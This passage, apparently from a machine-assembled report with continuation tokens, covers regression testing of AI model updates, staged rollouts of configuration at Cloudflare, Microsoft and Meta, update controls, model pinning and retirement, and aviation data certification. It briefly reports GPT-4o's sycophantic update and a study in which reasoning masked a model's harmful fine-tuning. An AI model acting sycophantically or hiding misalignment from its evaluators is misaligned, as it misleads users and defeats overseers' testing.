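A stricter rule would be to release only if the results rule out a drop of more than 3 points. Kaplan's method supports this kind of rule because it shows how large a change could have gone unnoticed. If the two versions get the same score on 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points, so a 3-point drop remains possible and the release would have to wait. With 864 tasks, the margin is 2.1 points and the release could go ahead.

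Long coding tasks are expensive to run hundreds of times for every edit, so some researchers try to choose a useful subset. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), running a selected 10% of the tasks used about 10% of the tokens on average. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model chose a fifth of the tasks in a coding benchmark. An agent based on GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the chosen tasks, compared with 64.5% of a random selection.

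However, a test set made up of the hardest tasks may be a poor choice for finding regressions, even if it finds many failures, because a task that both versions fail doesn't show that the new one is worse.

### Faults that nobody thought to measure

Adding tasks helps only if some of them test the behaviour that has got worse. Repeating OpenAI's release tests would not have measured GPT-4o's sycophancy, because none of them tested for it.

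Yang and colleagues studied why developers overlook such behaviour. For three tasks, they collected 60 plausible requirements, such as warning about the weather when planning a trip, and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. A developer could easily come to depend on that behaviour without having asked for it.

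Moving a prompt to a newer version of the same model cut satisfaction by more than 20% for 5.9% of these unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim.

Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt listed 19. Developers can still test for requirements they leave out of the prompt, if they know about them.

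A test's settings can also hide a fault. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, even though the models had changed on some of them. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it answered like a model trained on correct advice until more than three quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

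A company that tested only with reasoning on could therefore approve new weights and expose the fault months later by changing a default setting. Anthropic's March 2026 change to Claude Code was milder because it lowered the default amount of reasoning without turning it off, and Kaplan found that even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. The experiment used small models deliberately trained on bad advice, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary update has this effect.

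### Other checks and their costs

A broader test suite is the most direct remedy. It still covers only the behaviours people thought to include, but an unexpected fault elsewhere may lower the score on one of them. A wider set of evaluations exposed the harm from Claude Code's length limits. The work grows quickly, since Yang and colleagues needed over 1.5 million model calls to study 60 requirements, and people had to check the judges by hand.

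Engineers can also use prompt ablation, the line-by-line removal that Anthropic tried on Claude Code's prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a small example, in which a model calculates how long some workers need to finish a puzzle. The researchers removed each of three parts in turn and asked for five answers:

| Part removed | Answers that changed, of 5 |
|---|---|
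| The puzzle's size and the workers' speeds | 1 |
| The requirement to convert units | 5 |
| The instruction to report a smaller number | 0 |

Without the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds, the model couldn't work out the answer, but it usually gave the same number as before. So part of a prompt may be essential even if removing it rarely changes the answer on one example.

Ablation can also miss the effect of an important line when other lines repeat its content. *Beyond Recall* (2026) found no clear effect from removing single sentences from a description of a person's behaviour, probably for this reason. Lines can interact too, as Anthropic found with its length limits. Testing each line of a 50-line prompt on 864 tasks takes 43,200 runs, plus the baseline, and testing every pair takes more than a million.

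Ablation tests have sometimes found little harm from removing an instruction. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) tested an agent whose prompt told it to use no more access than it needed, running 206 tasks eight times each. Removing that wording lowered the base model's rate of safe success from 61.7% to 60.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance with so few tasks. Cutting the whole prompt to one line lowered the rate to 58.0%.

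Experts trying out a model can notice signs of faults that nobody had listed, as they did before the GPT-4o update. This takes skilled people's time and works best for faults that appear in most conversations, such as a change of tone. If a fault affects one conversation in 100, a tester who has 30 conversations has only a 26% chance of seeing it, and needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Yang and colleagues think that inspecting a few examples by hand won't be enough as models keep changing.

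A canary release tests the change on real requests, including ones that no tester would have written, but some customers get the worse version. It also needs far more data than a paired test, because the two groups of customers ask different things. To detect the fall from 70% to 67%, a company needs about 3,760 known outcomes in each group. If one conversation in 100 gets a rating, it needs 376,000 conversations per group, which is easy for a popular chatbot but could take a small company months. Even with more data, ratings won't reveal the problem if customers like the worse version, as they did with GPT-4o.

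## Staged rollout and safe failure in working release systems

Several large companies now release settings and data files through canaries and staged rollouts, much as they do with code. Most public descriptions of these systems come from the engineers who built them.

### Releasing settings like code

After its 2019 outage, Cloudflare began releasing ordinary firewall rules in stages. But the feature file and the kill switch behind its November and December 2025 outages still reached every server without a canary release. In December 2025, Cloudflare admitted to "a serious gap" between how it released software and how it released configuration. It made closing that gap the main task of a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work.

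Cloudflare already released software through a system it calls Health Mediated Deployment. The team that owns a service decides in advance which measurements show that a release has failed, how the release should spread and what to do if it goes wrong. The system follows this plan and checks the measurements at each step. If a step fails, it automatically starts restoring the previous version and can alert the team. Some teams choose longer pauses, and others set strict error limits and accept more false alarms.

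By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a tool called Snapstone that applies this process to configuration. Snapstone bundles a change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Teams choose what to package, such as a data file like the November feature file or a flag like the one involved in December. Before Snapstone, releasing settings gradually took each team a lot of work, and many settings went out all at once.

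Cloudflare says internal configuration changes now go out this way "in most cases" but doesn't list the exceptions. The promise doesn't cover settings that customers change themselves.

Cloudflare has also split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One example is Workers, which runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's servers. The copy that handles only non-paying customers gets new versions first, so those customers carry more of the risk from a faulty release. The copies that handle the most critical traffic get updates more slowly. In one week that spring, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the Workers software, often before the previous one had finished.

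Microsoft uses different speeds for different kinds of change. Its Azure Front Door service receives requests to companies' websites at more than 210 locations and passes them on. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe three release schedules:

| Kind of change | How Microsoft releases it |
|---|---|
| New versions of the service's own software | In stages over two to three weeks |
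| Shared security data, such as attack signatures | Daily, in several stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting |
| Customers' own settings | In stages, but historically worldwide within 5 to 10 minutes |

The security data resembles content CrowdStrike used to send to everyone at once. Microsoft's 12-hour wait shows that a large company can run a security service without sending all such data instantly. However, a list of suspicious addresses can probably wait longer than a rule against a new attack.

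### Finding the programs that use a setting

A canary helps only if the canary machines use the setting that has changed. Facebook engineers manage most settings through a system called Configerator. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* describes the 2015 version, in which a setting could have a test plan with several phases, such as testing on 20 servers and then on a cluster of thousands. The plan also listed the measurements to compare, and could check that people who got the new setting clicked on things about as often as everyone else.

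Configerator also tracked dependencies between settings files. If an application and its firewall both took a port number from the same shared file, changing that number updated the settings for both. But the dependency tracking didn't show which running programs would read the updated settings.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later extended its tests to cover that. According to @Scale, over 99% of Meta's thousands of services use Configerator, and at peak times people and automated tools make several sets of changes per second. At first, engineers tested a change by hand, applying it to one or two machines and watching for trouble. Then Meta automated the tests, but service owners had to list the settings that could affect their service. These lists went out of date, and they were hard to write because a service may use shared code that reads settings its owners don't know about.

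Meta now records which settings its millions of servers read. When an engineer changes a setting, a tool called AutoCanary finds the services that use it and runs the enrolled services' test plans in parallel. Any failed test blocks the change. AutoCanary covers over 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident. For each new service, Meta generates a test plan that engineers only have to accept.

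This kind of tracking would probably not have linked Cloudflare's November outage to the change that started it. AutoCanary traces a setting to the programs that read it, but the outage began with a change to a database permission. To catch the problem, a canary would have had to test each new feature file that Cloudflare's query produced.

In the 2026 podcast episode *Trust But Canary*, Meta also says it uses machine learning to reduce false alerts and more quickly find the change that caused a problem. It expects to need more safeguards as AI tools let its developers work faster.

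### What staging saves and what it costs

Suppose a security company protects 8.5 million computers, the number that CrowdStrike's update affected, and all of them are online. If the company sends a faulty file to every computer at once, all 8.5 million crash within minutes.

Now suppose the company releases the file in rings, starting with 0.1% of the computers and widening to 1%, 10% and 100%, with 30 minutes between steps. The first ring contains 8,500 computers. If the company notices the crashes and stops the release within 30 minutes, only those 8,500 are harmed.

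Staged rollout delays every good update. The last ring starts after three pauses, so 90% of customers wait 90 minutes for protection, and the average wait is about 87 minutes. CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, or roughly one every two hours, so each rollout could finish before the next began. Attackers would have up to an hour and a half longer to use a new technique against most customers.

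The saving depends on how quickly the company stops the release:

| Time until the company stops | Computers that have the faulty file |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 8,500 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 85,000 |
| 60 to 90 minutes | 850,000 |
| Over 90 minutes | 8.5 million |

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file in July 2024. With the same delay, 850,000 computers would still have crashed under this schedule. The rings need an automatic stop, or staff watching for the first crashes, to bring the number down to 8,500.

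### When health checks miss the fault

A staged rollout works only if a fault shows up in the measurements before the next stage begins. On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door failed worldwide after a staged rollout in which every health check had passed. Its servers loaded a bad set of customer settings without trouble, then crashed when a delayed task tried to clean up the old settings. By then the bad settings were everywhere, and the system had saved them as the "last known good" version, the copy it would use for recovery.

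Three weeks earlier, the protection system had blocked a faulty record, but staff clearing it up by hand bypassed the system and let the record spread. The resulting crashes mainly affected Europe and Africa.

Microsoft has since made its servers fully process new settings immediately, so this kind of fault appears within 10 seconds at each stage. It also closed the bypass and added stages with longer waits, which slowed worldwide delivery to about 45 minutes. By March 2026 it had cut delivery time to about 20 minutes, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) in *Azure Front Door*.

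Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a similar problem in another part of Azure on 30 September 2026. Customers use devices called ExpressRoute gateways to connect their own networks to Microsoft's cloud. The gateways run in redundant groups, and an update is supposed to leave some working while others restart. Microsoft's system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routing settings. The update then moved on to the remaining gateways, and some customers lost their connection. Microsoft had also paused these updates earlier, and when the pause expired, a large number resumed within a short time, which largely defeated the purpose of staging them.

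Health checks can also be too sensitive. The day before, a surge of traffic in Microsoft's Swedish data centres overloaded a service that supports its OpenAI models. An automatic check restarted any copy of the service that couldn't reach its database. The overload kept many copies from reaching it, so the restarts left fewer to handle the traffic, and those failed too. Customers had errors and delays for almost six hours. Service recovered within 18 minutes of engineers changing the check.

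All of these faults eventually caused crashes or lost connections, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse answers causes neither. Facebook's click comparison shows that a canary can measure both errors and people's behaviour, but a flattering chatbot may do better on behavioural measures, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's A/B test.

Thirty minutes would also be far too short. Even if a company compares a first ring of 8,500 users with everyone else, it needs about 1,930 rated conversations from the ring for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 70% to 67%. If users have one conversation a day and rate one in 100, that takes about 23 days. Anthropic has promised a waiting period for riskier changes to Claude Code, which would give the company more time to collect such data.

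### Failing stale, open or closed

Engineers also plan for the bad changes that get through. Cloudflare's teams reviewed what their programs do when they can't use new data, and now choose among three responses. A program that fails stale keeps using the last data that worked. One that fails open lets requests through without the broken check, and one that fails closed refuses the requests.

Cloudflare prefers to fail stale where it can. If its servers received another unreadable bot-detection file, they would reject it and keep using the old one. If they had no old file, they would fail open, because customers would rather have some unwanted bots than have their websites go down. Failing closed makes more sense for a check on who may read private data.

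Failing open also requires a sensible default. In November 2025, a default bot score of zero led some websites to turn real visitors away. Cloudflare proposed using "a passable classification" instead in its December plan.

Saved data can keep a service running when another organisation publishes a faulty update. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, the organisation that runs Germany's .de domain, published faulty security signatures that made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare says its public DNS service reduced the effect by serving stale (previously saved) answers. Similarly, an AI company could keep an old safety classifier running if a new one failed to load, so it would not have to choose between giving unscreened answers and shutting down the service.

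Falling back to old settings works only if those settings are good and the program has kept them. Azure Front Door had saved the faulty settings as its last known good version. A second defect then made its servers discard the settings they had already processed, and rebuilding them for hundreds of thousands of customers took about four and a half hours. Microsoft has changed the software so that a fault in one customer's settings makes it discard only that customer's copy.

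Microsoft has also added a process called the Food Taster to every server. It loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the rest of the server never receives the settings and keeps using the old ones. When engineers deliberately supplied faulty settings in a January 2026 test, the Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers were unaffected.

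The Food Taster can catch faults that appear when a server loads its settings. Because it handles no traffic, it would probably miss a fault that appears only in use, as CrowdStrike's did.

Cloudflare has tried to stop programmers from writing code that fails badly. AI reviewers check code against the company's mandatory engineering rules and flag possible violations for manual review. One rule forbids `unwrap()`, the call that stopped its traffic software in November, except in tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says the rules would have led reviewers to reject the code behind both 2025 outages. That is plausible, but it wrote the rules after it knew what the faults were.

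### Emergency access and drills

Cloudflare's dependence on its own log-in products slowed repairs in 2025, as it had in 2019. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and that access covered few tools. As part of Code Orange, Cloudflare created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. It also set up a team to update customers during an outage while engineers work on the repair.

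Microsoft now regularly breaks its systems on purpose to check that they recover. In February 2026 it simulated the complete loss of Azure Front Door, and the critical services that depend on it switched to their fallbacks without affecting traffic. Such drills test failures engineers have thought of, so they are better evidence against a repeat of a known fault than against a new one.

### Evidence that these systems work

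Code Orange caused an outage before it was complete. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. Staff removed prefixes by hand when customers asked, and engineers were automating this to make it safer. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new cleanup task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion. The request included a filter for these but left its value blank, so the server returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

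The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. Its slow progress limited the damage, but no health check stopped it. Cloudflare was still building the system that would have allowed a quick rollback. Cloudflare's report gives the length of the incident as 6 hours 7 minutes, although the times it lists add up to an hour less.

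In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) notes that work meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure. He thinks some of this is unavoidable, because a known risk remains until its safeguard is ready. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that would halt any process withdrawing prefixes too quickly or too widely.

The record since then looks better. Cloudflare's list of outage posts includes seven incidents that disrupted its own services between 12 June 2025 and 20 February 2026, and it had added no more by 25 October 2026, eight months later. However, Cloudflare decides which incidents to write about, and it finished the programme only in the spring. Companies also tend to start such programmes after an unusually bad run, so some improvement was likely anyway.

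Meta reports that configuration changes triggered a smaller share of its large incidents after it doubled AutoCanary's coverage. It doesn't publish the figures, and it introduced other protections at the same time, so AutoCanary may not account for the entire decrease.

Outsiders can check some of the failures. *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring business ThousandEyes, recorded the October 2025 outage as a global fault that lasted several hours. But outsiders can't see a bad change that a canary stopped. Meta describes one potentially large incident that it says it prevented, but the companies' accounts don't include the number of faulty changes their checks have caught in normal use, or the number of good ones they have blocked by mistake.

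## Customer control over when updates arrive

In a staged rollout, the vendor decides who gets a change first. Customers can also protect themselves by waiting, if the vendor lets them.

### What CrowdStrike customers can delay

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the sensor program but not the content files it downloaded. According to a Mount Holyoke College staff guide, a computer by default runs one version behind the newest, so its sensor is rarely much more than 30 days old. CrowdStrike recommends that customers stay within two versions of the newest to keep their breach warranty.

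Staying a version or two behind on sensor updates probably didn't help anyone on 19 July 2024. The weak code had been in the sensor since February, so a customer two versions behind most likely had it too, and the faulty file went to every version at once.

The following month, Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* reported that customers would be able to control content updates as well. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a reference page for administrators, lists the current settings. Customers choose one of these for each of four categories of content:

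| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Early access | The machines get new content before most customers do. |
| General release | The machines get it at general release, or after a delay of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours. |
| Pause | The machines get no new content. Customers can't choose this for the "system critical" category. |

Customers can also pin a category to one version and set a separate policy for each group of machines. Oddly, the page lists pinning as an option even for system critical content, where it would have much the same effect as a pause.

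CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes. A customer with a one-hour delay would have received it 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, but a two-hour delay would have avoided it. However, a delay only works if someone else receives the update earlier. If every customer had chosen two hours, the first crashes would have come two hours later.

### Microsoft's rules for security vendors

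Microsoft can put pressure on security companies through the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), its programme for vendors whose products protect Windows. Microsoft met with these vendors in September 2024 to discuss the CrowdStrike outage. In *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), Microsoft stressed that this was not a decision-making meeting, and that vendors had to provide both resilience and "agile, adaptive protection".

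By June 2025 Microsoft had turned the discussion into requirements. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), MVI members must release security updates gradually, in rings, monitor the results, and test their incident response plans. In 2026 Microsoft still describes deployment rings as part of the programme.

Vendors have good reason to comply, because Microsoft's *ELAM prerequisites* reserve early-launch drivers for MVI members. These drivers let antivirus software start before other drivers when Windows boots. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a company that can't meet the requirements "can't be a partner". He said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston is working with competitors to improve deployment* that dozens of vendors had met them and that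 some others were taking longer.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the rules are, because Microsoft's public membership criteria include a non-disclosure agreement and a yearly independent test of the product, but no ring sizes or waiting times. A vendor that sent a file to 1% of machines for five minutes might pass. The published rules also govern how the vendor releases updates, but don't require it to let customers delay them.

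Microsoft has also made it easier for security vendors to move their products out of the kernel, where CrowdStrike's crash took whole computers down. On 17 November 2026 it released the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products detect and block suspicious activity from outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* lists CrowdStrike's adoption for the first quarter of 2027. In it, CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would "augment" the company's kernel-level protection, so the kernel driver will probably stay for now.

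### The cost of waiting for detection rules

The main argument against customer control is that a customer who delays detection rules stays exposed to the attacks those rules would catch. At CrowdStrike's 2024 rate of 10 to 12 content updates a day, a customer with a 72-hour delay would always be missing the latest 30 to 36 updates.

It is unclear how many more break-ins delaying updates would cause. Neither CrowdStrike's root cause analysis nor Microsoft's summary of the September meeting gives a figure. Estimating it would require counting the attacks that each new rule stopped in its first 72 hours and that no older rule would have stopped. CrowdStrike could probably do this, but a customer couldn't.

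The settings are weak evidence of what the company thinks about delaying updates. It wouldn't offer a three-day delay if it expected every customer who used it to be hacked. But its sample "conservative" policy for critical systems delays only two categories, by 48 and 72 hours, and applies new allow and block lists immediately.

The best choice also differs between machines. A hospital might put a few test computers on early access and delay updates by several hours on the ones that run its wards. The test computers would then show conflicts with the hospital's other software that CrowdStrike's canary might miss.

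### Snapshots and moving aliases

Developers who build products on AI models have a similar choice. They can use a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, or an alias, which is a name that the company points at newer versions over time. In 2023, OpenAI explained that it offers snapshots because a new model may be better on most measures but worse at some tasks, so customers may want to stay on the old one (quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*).

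A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic used to put a date in its snapshot names, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. Since version 4.6 it has left out the date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but always refers to the same snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that a name like this can switch to a different snapshot.

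In Claude Code, the model that a name refers to can change. According to Anthropic's documentation, "opus" currently means Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's, so two colleagues who both choose "opus" could be using different models.

OpenAI's *Changelog* describes chat-latest as an alias whose snapshot changes regularly, and OpenAI recommends other models for live products. Google switched the "latest" aliases on the Gemini API to preview models in January 2026, whereas Google Cloud's *Model versions* states that the aliases there always point to a stable model.

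### Notice before a model goes away

A pin lasts only as long as the company keeps the model running. The three companies' recent retirements from their APIs came with very different amounts of warning:

| Model | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
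| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Specialised variants get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months, which appears to break the six-month rule, and OpenAI gives no reason beside the dates. One developer's complaint on the OpenAI Developer Community forum is titled "without required notice".

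Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. In 2025 it gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months, but every retirement date it has announced since December 2025 has come 60 to 62 days after the announcement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest date each current model might be retired, usually about a year after its release. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run on their clouds.

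Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so developers who had specified the exact version got a different model. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning of the switch.

Anthropic instead returns an error when a customer requests a retired Claude model. The error stops the customer's product, so somebody has to fix it at once. A redirect keeps the product running, but its answers may change without anyone at the customer's company noticing. The error may therefore be safer for a product that has to give consistent answers.

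The companies present notice periods as time to test the replacement. OpenAI advises running typical requests on both models before switching. However, its hosted evaluation tool was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and it refers customers to another product, Promptfoo. Customers who have fine-tuned a model on their own data lose that version along with the original. Price can matter too. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked OpenAI for a replacement for GPT-5 mini in the same cost range.

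### What a pin doesn't freeze

Anthropic doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it warns that the systems around the model can change. These include the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable model starts behaving differently, an update to these systems is the most likely cause.

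A customer who pinned Claude Fable 5 still got the new version of its biology classifier in August 2026. The invisible safeguard Anthropic first planned for that model would also have operated without a change to the model's name. Pinning could not have protected customers from the misconfigured servers that corrupted some of Claude's answers in 2025.

A company has a sensible reason to leave classifiers out of the pin. If people find a new way to get weapons advice from a model, the company has to block it on every version, or they will switch to an old one. CrowdStrike's refusal to let customers pause system-critical content follows similar logic. Still, Anthropic gives customers 60 days' warning before it retires a model, but its versioning policy doesn't commit it to any warning before it changes a classifier.

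OpenAI's deprecation policy covers how long a model stays available, not whether the systems around it stay the same.

Customers' control over prompt changes depends on who writes the prompt. Developers who use an API write the system prompt for their product and can keep it fixed. People who use a finished product get the company's prompt, even if they can choose the model. When Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026, programmers who had stayed on Opus 4.6 got the limits too.

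### Chat users

People who use a chatbot's app or website have much less control than developers. Companies usually remove a model from the chat menu long before they remove it from the API:

| Model | Left the chat menu | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 May 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

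The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the Claude menu date comes from *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, a blog post by the developer Hong. Business customers kept GPT-4o a little longer, until 3 April, in custom versions of ChatGPT.

A chat user could have moved to the API, but might not have found the same model there. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, OpenAI planned to withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, the chat version, from the API on 16 February. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots dated from 2024.

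A model can change while users can still select it. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt in January 2026. OpenAI also shortened its models' thinking time, and cut one of the settings by mistake. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moves individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

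Vendors can also change which model a menu option selects. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained that the "Medium" option had moved from GPT-5.5 to the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol without warning. Researchers can't repeat an experiment if the model keeps changing. In *Feature Request*, one asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of the chat version of GPT-5, so that its behaviour wouldn't change after people had published results.

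### Users' reactions to forced changes

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they protested. Sam Altman promised ample notice before any future removal, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI announced the final removal on 29 January 2026, with 15 days' notice.

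OpenAI (2026) justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, since free users no longer could. That share is also a lot of people. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the largest study of such reactions, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The first, in February 2023, removed erotic role-play from the companion app Replika. The second was the launch of GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor.

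| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health posts used words such as "depressed" and "suicide", but the researchers measured language and didn't assess anyone clinically. People who post on a chatbot forum are also likely to be among its keenest users, and De Freitas expects the average person to react less strongly. An unpopular update may bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have posted, so the rise in negative posts doesn't show that individual users' moods fell by the same amount.

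*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) drew on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It found that model updates could disrupt an AI companion's behaviour, and that users wrote standing instructions to try to preserve its personality. These instructions are a rough substitute for pinning a model version, because the model that follows them can still change.

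Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no companion platform had deliberately designed how a user's relationship with its chatbot should end. They expect more of these relationships to end as regulators demand protection for vulnerable users.

Some forced changes are meant to protect people, which makes it harder to argue that users should always be able to refuse them. Replika's update followed an Italian regulator's concerns about risks to children, although it also applied to adults in other countries. VentureBeat reported that critics of GPT-4o saw users' attachment to it as evidence that the model was unsafe. If they were right, letting people keep using it would have prolonged the harm.

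That is an argument for withdrawing a model, but it doesn't explain the short notice. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's withdrawal in January 2026, it cited low use and improvements to newer models that were meant to replace what people liked about the old one. Since it gave those reasons and did not say GPT-4o was dangerous, it could have given chat users as much notice as it gives developers.

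## Certification of data and parameter changes in aircraft and medical devices

Customers who delay or pin an update still rely on the vendor's testing. For aircraft and medical devices, a regulator also has to accept how the manufacturer develops and tests its software, and the rules cover some of the data that changes how the software behaves.

### Parameter data items

Aircraft makers use the DO-178C standard to show regulators that their software is safe to fly. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published it in December 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows companies to use another method if the regulator accepts it as equally safe. DO-178C sets objectives but lets developers choose how to meet them, according to Umer (2025), *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile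 Framework in Aerospace Software Development*.

DO-178C defines a parameter data item as a set of data that "influences the behavior of the software without modifying the executable object code", as quoted in *PDI’s*, a guide by the consultancy AFuzion. The data might tell the software which sensors an aircraft has, or switch a function on or off as a feature flag does. The manufacturer tracks the item separately from the code. Zhong, Tan and colleagues (2025), who work for China's civil aviation certification centre, write in *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* that if the two share one part number, the data count as part of the code and are certified with it. Under DO-178C's definition, CrowdStrike's Channel File 291 and Cloudflare's feature file would both have been parameter data items.

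The developer first writes requirements for the file, including its structure and each element's type and permitted range. DO-178C then sets two objectives, explained in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022). The forum is a user group for these standards, and its papers aren't official policy.

One objective is that the file is correct and complete. It must contain every element in the requirements and no others, and each element must have the right value, not just one within the permitted range. The other objective is that verification has covered every element in the file, which the forum compares to measuring how much of a program's code its tests have run.

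How much a developer must do depends on the worst result of a failure:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | File correct and complete | Every element covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Required, with an independent check | Required, with an independent check |
| B | Hazardous | Required, with an independent check | Required, with an independent check |
| C | Major | Required | Required |
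| D | Minor | Required | Not required |
| E | No effect on safety | Not required | Not required |

A data file normally takes the highest level of any software that uses it, though Zhong and colleagues note that a safety analysis can assign a different one.

### When the data and code need testing together

*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes in the standard, describes the main conditions under which a company can verify a new data file without retesting the code. Earlier tests must have shown that the code handles values throughout the permitted range and responds safely to a file with the wrong structure or attributes. If the company can't show this, it has to verify the file together with the code.

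CrowdStrike's sensor would have met neither condition, because it had been tested only with wildcards and did not check for a missing value. Under DO-178C, CrowdStrike would therefore have had to test each new file together with the sensor. A test that triggered the new rule would have crashed the test machine.

When a file changes, Zhong and colleagues recommend working out whether the change affects how the code uses the file. Engineers then retest the file, and also the code if its use of the file is affected. In one of their cases, a flight data recorder's software read a file that set how much storage each kind of data received. Although this was Level D software, the developers chose to retest both the file and the code after every change. That meant more testing, but nobody had to judge which changes were harmless. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers wrongly judged that switching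 off their test tool was harmless.

### Data that arrives after certification

Some data doesn't exist when the regulator approves the software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of an engine control computer with an air pressure sensor. Every sensor is slightly different, so the factory calibrates each one and loads a matching table of corrections. The software is Level A, because a sensor error could make the engine flame out. There could be thousands of tables, so nobody can verify them all in advance.

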